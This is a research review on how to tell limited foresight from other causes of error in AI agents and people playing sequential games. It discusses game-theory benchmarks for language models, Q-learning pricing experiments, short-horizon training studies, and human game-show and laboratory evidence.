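The fitted λ depends on more than rationality. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) point out that multiplying every payoff by 10 divides the fitted λ by 10. For language models, λ also reflects the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that assuming a constant bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium model they tried. A fitted look-ahead depth should likewise be taken seriously only if it predicts new choices better than a similarly simple rule.

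A player may also have a low fitted depth because they expect a weak opponent. In the model from *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010), a level-k player gives the best response to a level-(k − 1) player, and backward induction corresponds to an infinite k. Players guess which rules others are following and use past play to improve their guesses. Someone who could solve the whole game but expects weak opponents would therefore play at a low level and get a low fitted depth.

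### Other reasons for a wrong move

How well doubt about the opponent can explain a wrong move depends on the game. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will choose the wrong move with probability e at each decision. Grab is then worth −1 + 4e and Share is worth 4 − 3e, so Grab is better only if e is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Ordinary doubt is too small to explain a Grab here. In games where a little doubt is enough to explain a wrong move, researchers usually control for it by having the agent play a programmed opponent with a fixed strategy, which they explain to the agent.

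Concern for the other player can make an agent look far-sighted. Player 2 finishes with more after Share than after Grab, so player 1 may share out of generosity. A language model may also choose Share because the word sounds nicer than "Grab", or because it has learned that cooperating is the recommended answer in similar games. Giving the moves neutral names, such as A and B, removes the effect of the words. A computer opponent gives the agent less reason to be generous.

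Changing only player 2's payoffs tests for several of these explanations at once. Suppose that punishing now costs player 2 a point and that Split leaves player 2 with nothing. Player 2 should then ignore a Grab and stop after a Share, so grabbing brings player 1 3 points and sharing brings 1. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as before, but the correct opening has changed:

| What determines player 1's opening | Original game | Altered game |
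|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Grab | Grab |
| Generosity, or a remembered answer | Share | Share |
| Backward induction | Share | Grab |

An agent that misreads the rules could produce any of these patterns. Researchers can check for this by asking the agent what each player would receive after particular sequences of moves. To check for arithmetic errors, they can give it the same calculations without an opponent. Arithmetic errors should also push the agent sometimes towards the immediate reward and sometimes away from it, whereas a short horizon always pushes it towards the immediate reward.

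Raman and colleagues organise the skills in STEER by which other skills each one depends on, so researchers can trace a failure to a simpler skill. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the 14 models they tested, did worse than random guessing at choosing the best response to a move it had been told. That model is long out of date, but if any model fails this simpler test, its wrong answers on backward induction would be poor evidence of short-sightedness.

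Testing agents on games with new payoffs and varied depths helps rule out memorized solutions. If an agent does well on short games but steadily worse as the decisive payoff moves further away, limited look-ahead is a plausible explanation. If it solves a famous game but fails a disguised version of the same depth, it probably remembered the answer.

Wording can greatly change how a model plays even when the payoffs stay the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun gave two language models three descriptions of the bluffing game. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time under the original description and 65 to 67 per cent under the other two, while Claude Haiku stayed at 58 or 59 per cent under all three. The new descriptions also displayed the legal range of claims more prominently, so the experiment doesn't establish which change caused the difference.

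### A benchmark for a different game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper corrects a first version that appeared earlier in 2026. They ran 1,855 games among seven language models, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players exchanged messages before each choice. In the first version, they described matches of random length with a maximum that the players knew, and measured cooperation against the backward-induction solution, which is to defect in every round.

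In fact, every match lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompts gave the models the current round number and not the total. Backward induction has to start from a known last round, and without one, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison. In the valid responses, the models cooperated about 90 per cent of the time through round 15. By the first version's standard, this was an almost complete failure of backward induction, but it may have been good play given that the models didn't know which round was the last.

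The transcripts also contained moves that no model had made. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as a defection, which is also the backward-induction move. Of the 1,920 moves by Moonshot's model Kimi K2, 1,498 were recorded this way, and the first version had interpreted the results as well-timed strategic defection. In an auction game, the software replaced unusable answers with the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to play perfectly. The corrected analysis counts a move only if it matches one that can be recovered from the model's raw reply.

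The solution for the bluffing game was also wrong. The first version calculated a target bluffing rate of 34 per cent from payoffs that differed from those in the software. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then solved the game as the models had played it and found an equilibrium in which players bluff two-thirds of the time when their private number is 3 or lower. In each case, the models' behaviour appeared to fit or violate a theory that did not describe their game. Researchers can avoid this by solving the game from the code that runs it and checking that the prompt gives the players all the information the solution assumes.

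### Scoring every decision when cards are hidden

Simple backward induction requires players to see every move. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent probably holds, which depends on how the opponent plays. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, therefore score decisions against an approximate equilibrium that the CFR+ algorithm computes for each game. They tested three open-weight language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, including two simplified forms of poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

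At every decision, Kingston and colleagues record the model's action and ask it, in a separate query that doesn't mention the action, how likely the opponent is to have each possible card or other hidden information. One score measures how far this stated belief is from the correct belief about an opponent who plays the equilibrium. Another measures how often the action is a best response to the stated belief. Together, the scores distinguish a player that acts against accurate beliefs from one that acts sensibly on false ones, which a win rate doesn't do.

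The stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. An agent that never revised its starting belief would have come closer. The scores for actions are harder to interpret, because a random action is often a best response. In Kuhn poker, the simplest of the five games, the model OLMo chose a best response to its own stated belief 52 per cent of the time, but random play would have scored 50 per cent. Qwen scored 44 per cent in Liar's Dice, where random play would have scored 14 per cent, so its actions in that game followed its beliefs to some extent.

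The language model never varied its action in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium player varied its action with the situation. An agent that always makes the same move can still match the solution at many decision points, so Kingston and colleagues withhold a belief score if the model gave one action and one belief regardless of what it saw. Part of this rigidity arose because the models were set to always pick their most likely output. Raising the temperature slightly reduced the number of combinations with constant responses from 16 to 5, out of 46 in which the test could detect them.

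Kingston and colleagues script the opening moves of a game and then let the model continue, so that they can test decisions that equilibrium play almost never reaches. Across nine pairings of a model with a game, the model's choices were closer to the equilibrium than random play in three, further away in three, and inconclusive in three. But a choice far from the equilibrium need not lose points, because some decisions have several equally good moves. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger game, Qwen chose a move within 0.01 points of the best available at 88 per cent of its decisions. Reporting regret as well as the match rate avoids treating such moves as mistakes.

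If player 1 grabs, asking it separately what player 2 will do next would help show whether it failed to foresee the punishment or gave it no weight. This evidence would be indirect, because the belief a model states in one query may differ from whatever guides its action in another. In the tests by Kingston and colleagues, the belief and action prompts also described the opponent differently, which might explain some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions.

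### How people score

People often depart from backward induction too, even for large prizes. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026), in *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, analysed 10,071 rounds of a wheel game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. After seeing the result, each can stop or spin again and add the second result to the first. The contestant closest to 100 without going over advances to a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

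Backward induction starts with the third contestant, who almost always has an obvious choice. The second contestant, if ahead of the first, should stop on 60 or more. The first contestant has to beat two people and should stop only on 70 or more. First contestants made the right choice 93.4 per cent of the time and second contestants 95.9 per cent, but most of these choices were easy. In hard cases, where the first spin landed close to the stopping point, the figures fell to 72.9 and 79.5 per cent. When first contestants made a mistake, it was nearly always to stop too early. With recent prizes, stopping on 60 reduced a first contestant's expected winnings by $1,189, and stopping on 65 reduced them by $393.

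Klein Teeselink and colleagues compared three explanations for the early stopping: random error, omission bias, and limited foresight. Contestants with omission bias would rather be knocked out by someone else's spin than by going past 100 themselves. Contestants with limited foresight think only about beating the next person. Limited foresight should make the first contestant stop too early but not affect the second, because the second has only one opponent left to beat. Omission bias should affect both.

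When the model included only random error, first contestants in hard cases spun again 21.7 percentage points less often than it predicted. Adding omission bias reduced this gap to 10.4 points, but second contestants then spun 11.2 points more often than predicted. Adding limited foresight instead of omission bias brought both gaps below 2 points. Tenorio and Cason's earlier *To Spin or Not to Spin?* favoured omission bias for the same game, but it had too few informative decisions by second contestants to distinguish between the two explanations.

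In the best-fitting model, about 41 per cent of contestants look only one step ahead. This share fell from 65 per cent in the earliest of four periods to 18 per cent in the latest, so a single figure for human foresight would be misleading. These contestants were playing for a prize that came after the wheel game, which gave them a strong incentive to think about the third contestant, yet they still played short-sightedly. A test of behaviour alone would therefore not reveal whether an agent that plays like them had a short training horizon.

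Laboratory experiments often use the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which makes both piles grow. Suppose the piles start at 4 and 1 and double with each pass, each player has at most two turns, and the player who doesn't take gets the smaller pile. If both players always pass, player 1 gets the larger pile. At the last turn, player 2 should take 32, because passing would bring only 16. Player 1 should therefore take 16 at the turn before, because passing would bring only 8. By the same reasoning, player 1 should take 4 at the first turn.

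Ho and Su identify two common violations of backward induction: people depart further from the solution in longer games ("limited induction"), and their play moves towards it with repetition ("time unraveling"). Neither pattern necessarily shows an inability to look ahead. If player 2 passes at the second turn with probability p, then passing at the first turn and taking at the third gives player 1 an average of 16p + 2(1 − p). This is more than the 4 from taking at the first turn whenever player 1 expects more than one opponent in seven to pass. A player who counts only immediate reward also takes at the first turn, so a perfect score in the centipede game doesn't show whether a player has foresight.

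Records of what people look at are more direct evidence of how they reason. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) had people bargain over several rounds and tracked which information they looked up on a computer display. Backward induction begins with the final round, so a bargainer who never looks up that round's payoffs can't be reasoning back from them. The searches showed that people looked ahead only to a limited extent. A similar test for a language model could make it request each payoff separately, though a model might look up a payoff and still not use it.

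Johnson and colleagues also used a computer opponent to test whether fairness explained why offers averaged $2.11, well above the backward-induction solution. If it did, people should have offered the computer the backward-induction amount, but their offers to it were only a little lower than $2.11. People quickly learned backward induction when trained. When they then bargained with untrained people, offers settled halfway between the solution and $2.11, so bargainers who know backward induction can still miss the solution when their opponents don't know it.

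## Experiments that set the horizon in training

No published study appears to have trained agents on a short horizon and then scored them against the backward-induction solution of a multi-step game. Researchers could do this with few resources by training otherwise identical agents at several discount factors on a small solved game, such as Grab/Share, and comparing their regret at each decision point. Existing experiments each do part of this. A few compare trained agents with a backward-induction solution but don't shorten the horizon. Economists have varied the discount factor of simple pricing programs, though in markets with no last round. Work on language models mostly varies the length of the task. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the training horizon in a gridworld, a simulated grid that an agent moves around, but to test short horizons as a safeguard.

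### Agents compared with backward induction

The closest design is in *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). The games have a fixed number of rounds, and player 2 has to infer player 1's private information from player 1's moves. Training starts with the last round. Once the agents have learned to play it, the algorithm estimates the value of each position at the start of that round, adds this value to the rewards of the round before, and trains the agents on that earlier round. It repeats this back to the first round, so each practice game lasts only one round.

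In Grab/Share, this method would train the last move first and the opening last, and so reach the backward-induction solution. Every practice game is as short as possible, but the training is not myopic, because the added values are continuation values. Without them, the same practice would amount to training at γ = 0. Training one group of agents with the added values and another without them would come close to the missing experiment. Chen and colleagues also start practice games from randomly chosen positions, so the agents learn to play positions that ordinary games rarely reach.

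Agents can miss a game's solution even when nobody has deliberately shortened their horizon. Spiliopoulos (2009), in *Learning backward induction*, tested whether neural networks could learn to solve two-stage games with a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. In new games, the networks predicted the equilibrium about 70 per cent of the time. They also shared two inconsistencies with human players. They played the second stage differently depending on whether it followed a first stage or stood alone, and they changed their first move when a fixed payoff of the same value replaced the second stage.

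*Completion vs Optimality* (2026) compares policy gradient, a family of training algorithms that includes PPO, with the exact solution to a single-agent task. Working hard on the most rewarding activity brings high rewards but causes damage, and too much damage ends the task early. Damage carries no penalty at first, so the earliest updates push the agent towards maximum effort. The resulting early exits cut episodes short, and an agent can learn to behave short-sightedly in a task that its designers meant to be long. A study of short horizons would therefore need a comparison group trained on the full horizon, because some of the same mistakes would occur there too.

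A language model can also use backward induction within a single answer. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a model that, after reinforcement learning on economics problems, drew the tree of a sequential game, then named and applied backward induction. A version trained only to imitate examples went through the payoffs informally. The comparison uses reasoning transcripts from one game, and neither version had a shortened horizon.

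### How a pricing program learns

The clearest evidence on the discount factor comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs setting prices for competing firms would learn to keep them high without communicating. A firm that undercuts its rival gains customers at once, but it may lose more later if the rival retaliates. This temptation resembles the one in Grab/Share.

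The programs use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted total reward from taking that action and then choosing as well as possible. In the pricing experiments, the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Each period has four steps:

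1. The program finds the entries for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest one. Sometimes it picks a price at random, though less and less often as training goes on.
2. It receives its profit for the period, r, and the two new prices become the next situation, s′.
3. It calculates a fresh estimate of what its price was worth, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the highest entry for the next situation.
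4. It moves the old entry part of the way towards the fresh estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate, α, determines how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. Suppose α is 0.15 and the entry for undercutting a high-priced rival is 6. The program undercuts, earns 0.4 in that period, and reaches a situation whose best entry is 5.6. At γ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.95 × 5.6 = 5.72, so the entry falls to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 5.72, or about 5.96. If this keeps happening, the entry approaches 5.72. The program stops undercutting once the entry for some other price is higher.

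Each update uses only one period of profit, but the entries for the next situation already include estimates of later profit. If a rival retaliates for several periods, the entries for those periods fall first, and repeated visits then lower the entry for the price cut that provoked the retaliation. At γ = 0.95, the training horizon is about 20 periods by the 1/(1 − γ) rule. At γ = 0, the last term of the update disappears and each entry becomes a running average of immediate profit.

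### Profits at different discount factors

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms with equal costs. They ran each setting 1,000 times and normally stopped a run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods in a typical setting. They measured the outcome on a scale where 0 is the profit from one-shot competition and 100 per cent is the profit the firms would earn as a joint monopoly.

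At γ = 0.95, the programs earned more than 80 per cent of the possible gain. This share fell smoothly as γ decreased, reaching 16 per cent at γ = 0.35. Even the 16 per cent overstates the effect, because the programs could choose among only 15 prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would already give a gain of about 12 per cent. Programs with a short horizon therefore priced almost competitively, as did programs that had no memory of past prices and could not retaliate.

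A lower γ affects these figures in two ways. First, high prices can be an equilibrium only if the firms are patient enough, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this market, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly price at any γ above about 0.4. Second, profits began to fall well before γ was that low, so over part of the range, training led the programs to lower prices even though they gave the future enough weight for monopoly prices to be an equilibrium.

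Below γ = 0.35, profits rose again slightly, although shorter-sighted firms should have found it harder to keep prices up. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because γ also affects the speed of learning. It determines how much of each new estimate comes from older entries in the table, so lowering it makes the program respond faster to new information. Fast updating can disrupt learning while the other firm is still experimenting. A researcher who changes only γ may therefore mistake an effect of learning speed for an effect of the horizon. Repeating the comparison at several learning rates would help separate the two.

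Because the market has no last period, Calvano and colleagues could not use backward induction as their standard. Instead, they calculated the best response to each program's final strategy and measured how much the other program lost by not playing it, which is a form of regret. In the γ = 0.95 setting they examined most closely, both programs played best responses in about half the runs. The average loss was 0.2 per cent in situations that arose in the final pattern of play and 1.8 per cent across all situations. The programs very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since they had learned less about situations they seldom visited. Measuring only the prices they settled on would have hidden these mistakes.

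### High prices without foresight

Programs that ignore the future can still end up with high prices. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms produced less than in the one-shot equilibrium, which raised prices, and the reduction was even larger when they were myopic and had no memory. Myopic firms without memory had nothing to gain from producing less, because they could not punish one another and any later punishment would have carried no weight in training. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspect that the firms had failed to learn their best strategy.

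Discounted regret can distinguish such a failure from deliberate restraint. A program trained at γ = 0 has regret if it charges a high price when undercutting would immediately earn more, while a program trained at γ = 0.95 may have no regret at the same price if undercutting would bring retaliation.

Later papers disagree about how often high prices reflect real strategic restraint. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning with limited experimentation can settle on stable high prices whether or not those prices fit equilibrium incentives. *Algorithmic Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, responds to a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes of programs that update only the entry for the price they charged. It argues that the outcome depends on whether such programs explore at random or mechanically, and that they do learn collusive strategies when they explore at random.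 Both papers attribute the results partly to how a program explores, so researchers should keep exploration constant when they compare horizons.

Simultaneous pricing also differs from games such as Grab/Share, where the players take turns. In Klein's model of pricing programs, firms alternate moves, each price lasts two periods, and a firm responds only to its rival's current price. A firm that undercuts its rival therefore faces the reply while its own price still applies. If the program's designers count both periods as one step, even a program with γ = 0 would take some of the retaliation into account. Calvano and colleagues warn that committing to a price may itself make coordination easier. High prices in the alternating model are therefore weaker evidence that the programs look far ahead than high prices under simultaneous pricing.

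### Short games before a longer one

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a series of short games before a longer one. The sequence began with a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, then one for four players, and then a three-round public goods game. In the public goods game, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among everyone. The last stage was a ten-round version of this game in which players could also pay to punish each other.

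After each stage, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the record of the game and wrote strategic lessons, which the experimenters put in the players' later prompts. They did not fine-tune the players, so the experiment tests the effect of advice drawn from short games and is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning on a short horizon.

| Preparation for the ten-round game | Average payoff in tokens | Difference from no preparation |
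|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | |
| Three-round public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All short games, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| All short games, in order of complexity | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| Same sequence, but with neutral lessons | 251.1 | +18.6% |

The neutral lessons offered only general advice, such as considering the options carefully. Players who received them earned more than players with no preparation, so the short games themselves did not cause the loss. In the group with strategic lessons, 62 per cent of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou classified showed what they call "learned pessimism", compared with less than 5 per cent in the group with neutral lessons. One model given strategic lessons cited the earlier four-player game as its reason to defect from the first round.

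The 27 per cent drop was not a loss of foresight. A player who contributes one token gets back only 0.4. By backward induction, players who care only about their own tokens and know that the tenth round is the last will therefore never contribute or punish, just as they would always defect in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. The advice to defect was closer to this solution than the behaviour of the unprepared players, who earned more because they departed from it together. The comparison also does not show how much of the loss came from smaller contributions and how much from punishment, since Madmoun and Lahlou list a cooperation rate of 0 per cent with either set of lessons.

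### Language models trained on short tasks

Most experiments on language models train them on short tasks and test them on longer ones. If the only reward comes at the end, a shorter task gives a shorter training horizon. But a longer test also gives the model more chances to make a mistake and longer, less familiar inputs. The tasks rarely include a tempting step that backfires later, so failure on the longer versions does not necessarily show a lack of foresight.

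Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, made long tasks by chaining school-level maths problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final answer. Before training, the model solved 35.1 per cent of two-problem chains. Training on single problems raised this only to 39.4 per cent and did not improve performance on longer chains. Training on single problems and then on two-problem chains raised the two-problem score to 56.2 per cent.

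Gradually lengthening the training chains also helped the model solve chains slightly longer than any it had trained on. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 15.6 per cent of four-problem chains, up from 6.7 per cent. Training only on five-problem chains did not help and was no better than training with a short horizon, because the untrained model solved fewer than 4 per cent of the five-problem chains and so received very little reward to learn from.

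*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in exercises on data structures. One version of a model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised whole sequences, such as inserting a number, deleting one and inserting another, with a reward for the correct final list. Training on single operations improved those operations but gave little or no help with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both single operations and mixed sequences. In tasks that required combining results from separate branches, the version trained on single steps performed the individual steps nearly perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as the tasks grew.

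*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports better transfer after training with a reduced horizon, which seems to conflict with the results above. Its tasks keep the decision rules the same and vary only the number of actions needed. Longer tasks made training unstable. Training improved when the agent could use larger actions that bundled several steps, or when the overall goal was divided into subgoals. Models trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks. The short training still included the kinds of decision that the longer tasks required, whereas a single maths problem or list operation never requires the model to use its result in a later step.

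*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) comes closer to manipulating the horizon directly, by limiting how many actions a web-browsing agent can take during training. Agents limited to five actions learned quickly, but their performance then declined with further training. Agents with a higher limit learned slowly, and their choices stayed quite random. They did better on a complex content-management site that required exploration, but the limit made little difference on a simpler Reddit-style site. A limit of five actions prevents an agent from practising a longer search, so the advantage of a higher limit could come from practice in exploring as well as from rewards that reinforce actions further back.

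### A model that was perfect at four steps

An experiment on table-processing tasks shows that a failure on long tasks can easily look like short-sightedness. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks that required 4, 8 or 16 operations, such as sorting a table or removing some of its rows. At each step, the model saw the tables made so far and two instructions, only one of which was the correct next step. It chose one and wrote the corresponding command. The software rejected wrong commands without damaging anything, and the model had up to twice as many attempts as the task had steps.

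The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct actions. There was no delayed reward, and every training example gave the right action for the step at hand. A model with 1.7 billion parameters produced these results on 20 tasks of each length:

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for these tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
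| Tasks of the same length as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Nie and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes were causing later ones by restoring the correct state before each decision. After the fourth step, the model trained on 4-step tasks still chose correctly only 69 per cent of the time in 8-step tasks and 50 per cent in 16-step tasks, where choosing between the two instructions at random would do about as well. Accumulated mistakes therefore cannot explain the whole failure.

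Without further training, the same model did far better when it saw only the contents of the tables needed for the next step. In 16-step tasks, its accuracy after the fourth step rose to 98 per cent, and it completed 18 of the 20 tasks. Part of the improvement came from the hint about which tables mattered, but hiding the irrelevant contents also helped. When the experimenters named the relevant tables in both versions, the model completed 7 of 20 tasks with every table visible and 19 of 20 with the irrelevant contents hidden. A longer prompt alone had little effect in another test, where adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step tasks reduced the number completed only from 8 to 7.

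The model mainly had trouble choosing among the available steps when it saw more accumulated work than it had in training. These tasks did not require it to give up an immediate reward for a later one, and Nie and colleagues note that they did not test whether a model can learn from delayed rewards. Training by imitation may also have contributed to the poor transfer. In the data-structure exercises, He and colleagues found that models trained by imitation did well on familiar lengths but declined sharply on longer ones, while models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better.

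*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) shows how a harness, the program that gives a model its prompts and runs its tools, can keep the model's inputs familiar. The paper's harness stores a long document outside the prompt and lets the model write code that passes small pieces to further copies of the model. After reinforcement learning on short inputs, the model with this harness also worked on inputs 2 to 64 times as long, while the model without it improved less. In one task, the training inputs had up to 64,000 tokens and the test inputs had 2 to 4 million.

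The longer tasks in these experiments mostly have more text, not more moves before a payoff. The harness can solve them by repeating a procedure that worked on the shorter tasks. A game in which the right opening depends on a payoff ten moves later might not divide into independent pieces this way, so the result does not show that short training would be enough for such a game.

### Lost foresight and accumulated error

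An agent can fail at long tasks because its errors accumulate, even if it is not short-sighted. If it makes each decision correctly 95 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete 81 per cent of 4-step tasks, 66 per cent of 8-step tasks and 44 per cent of 16-step tasks. An agent that lacks foresight may instead fail at the first decision, by taking a reward that leads to a larger loss. Unfamiliar inputs are a third possible cause of failure, as the table-processing experiment showed.

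Each cause should respond differently to changes in the test:

| Change in the test | Accumulated error | Lost foresight | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the correct state before every decision | Late decisions become as accurate as early ones | Errors remain wherever the immediate reward favours the wrong move | Late decisions stay less accurate |
| Delay the decisive payoff, with the same number of decisions | Little change | More errors | Little change |
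| Add decisions that need no foresight | Fewer tasks completed | Little change | Fewer tasks completed |

Restoring the correct state lets experimenters tell accumulated error apart from the other two causes, lost foresight and confusion about the input. They can tell those two apart this way only if some of the decisions require foresight. Nie and colleagues could attribute the errors to confusion about the input because no decision in their tasks required foresight.

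Their experiments also include a failure that does look like accumulated error. In one test with 16-step tasks, showing a model only the two most recent tables raised its accuracy from 72 to 92 per cent when the current state was correct, but it completed only 4 of 20 tasks. If each decision had an independent 92 per cent chance of success and any mistake made the task fail, the model would complete about 5 of 20. But the model could retry rejected commands, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

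Whether mistakes accumulate depends on whether the agent can recover from them. A 27-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the table tasks completed 16 of 20 long ones, although it did not choose correctly at every step in any of them when tested from restored states. In a separate experiment on simulated science tasks, adding longer examples to the training raised the same model's step-by-step agreement with the reference solution from 70 to 82 per cent, but the model completed only 27 of 90 attempts, compared with 46 after training on short tasks alone. The number of completed tasks and the accuracy of individual decisions are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

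In the experiment with chained maths problems, the model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems before training. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 0.828², or 68.5 per cent, of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1 per cent. Motwani and colleagues add a second factor for skills that only longer tasks require, such as keeping track of earlier answers. This factor would have to be about 0.51 to account for the two-problem result. The gap shows that the errors were not independent, but it doesn't indicate short-sightedness, since the model had no reason to answer the first problem differently because of the second.

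Researchers can test foresight by including traps, moves that look best at the time but lead somewhere worse. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) does this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. One version of the agent takes the link that seems best at each step. Another uses beam search, which keeps several promising paths open, and a third tries out continuations before choosing. As the questions required more links, the first version's accuracy fell sharply, and beam search brought only limited improvement. Both often fell into traps at the first step, before any mistakes could have accumulated. These tests varied how the agent chose its moves, not its training horizon, so they do not show whether short-horizon training would make a model more likely to fall into the same traps.

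## Tests of language models in sequential and repeated games

The studies in this section test how already-trained language models play games. None of them varied the models' training, so they can't show whether short-sighted or far-sighted play results from the length of the training horizon. Most of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. Textbooks cover both, so a model may have learned the standard advice by imitation, without receiving a reward for a later consequence.

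These studies can, however, test whether play changes with the length of the game. A one-step player defects in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however long the game lasts. So if a model plays differently when researchers change only what it is told about the game's length, it is using information that a one-step player would ignore. It may still be following a remembered rule, such as "cooperate in long games", without calculating anything.

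### Telling the players when the game ends

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, made this comparison with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Two agents decide in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. In the baseline, the agents did not know how many periods the game would have. In the finite-periods treatment, Chupilkin told them there would be exactly ten. Two further treatments kept the length unknown and added either a third agent or a channel for public messages. Each model played 20 games per treatment, for a total of 320 games.

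In the baseline, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. In the finite-periods treatment, where the agents knew the game's length, every game did. Attacks ended 81.3 per cent of games with a third agent and 42.5 per cent of games with public messages. The agents also wrote private notes explaining their choices. Backward induction was the main argument in 27.3 per cent of the notes in the finite-periods treatment, compared with 1.2 per cent in the baseline.

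Sonnet's games are the best evidence that knowing the game's length mattered. None of its baseline games ended in an attack, but all of its finite-periods games did. A one-step player would have attacked immediately in both. GPT-5's games are less informative because 96.3 per cent of them ended in an attack across the four treatments, so knowing the length could make little difference. In the finite-periods treatment, the models usually attacked well before the last period, with 60 of the 80 attacks coming in the first period and only one in the tenth and last.

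The notes are weaker evidence than the attacks. Chupilkin classified them by recurring phrases, so the 27.3 per cent measures how often the models used the language of backward induction, not whether they carried it out correctly. The prompt also asked for an action, a message and the reasoning, listed in that order, so a model may have written its explanation after choosing its action.

It is also unclear whether attacking from the start was the right answer, because Chupilkin gave the models only a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and points add up over the periods. Both players attack in period ten. In period nine, keeping the peace brings 3 points and then 1, for a total of 4, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5. Peace therefore breaks down in period nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier period.

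If the outcomes are instead worth 4, 3, 2 and 0 points, the ranking is the same, but keeping the peace in period nine brings 3 + 2 = 5, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings only 4. Nine periods of peace followed by an attack in the tenth is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so is attacking from the start. Gemini wrote in one note that attacking from the start was the only subgame-perfect strategy. Constant defection is the only such strategy in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma of known length, so the model may have applied that textbook result here, where it doesn't quite fit.

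Smaller and older models respond less to the length of a game. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played a ten-round public goods game in which each player could contribute up to 20 tokens a round and got back only 0.4 of a token for each one contributed. In another version, the game continued after each round with a stated probability. Only the 32-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, clearly responded to the difference. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no known end, depending on the temperature setting. The smaller models, and models of any size without instruction tuning, contributed about the same in both versions.

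### Cooperation in the last round

Teo also told the models when they had reached the last round. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. In the main experiment, which covered 360 combinations of model and settings with 24 groups of players each, average contributions rose slightly over the ten rounds at every model size, whereas human contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and keep to it, without reasoning about which round they are in.

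Contributing in the last round does not show a lack of foresight, however, because even a player that considers only the current round would contribute nothing. A model that contributes then either cares about something besides its own tokens or is following a habit. A change in behavior between earlier rounds and the last is better evidence about foresight. If a player cooperates for nine rounds and defects only in the tenth, it probably cooperated earlier for the sake of later rounds.

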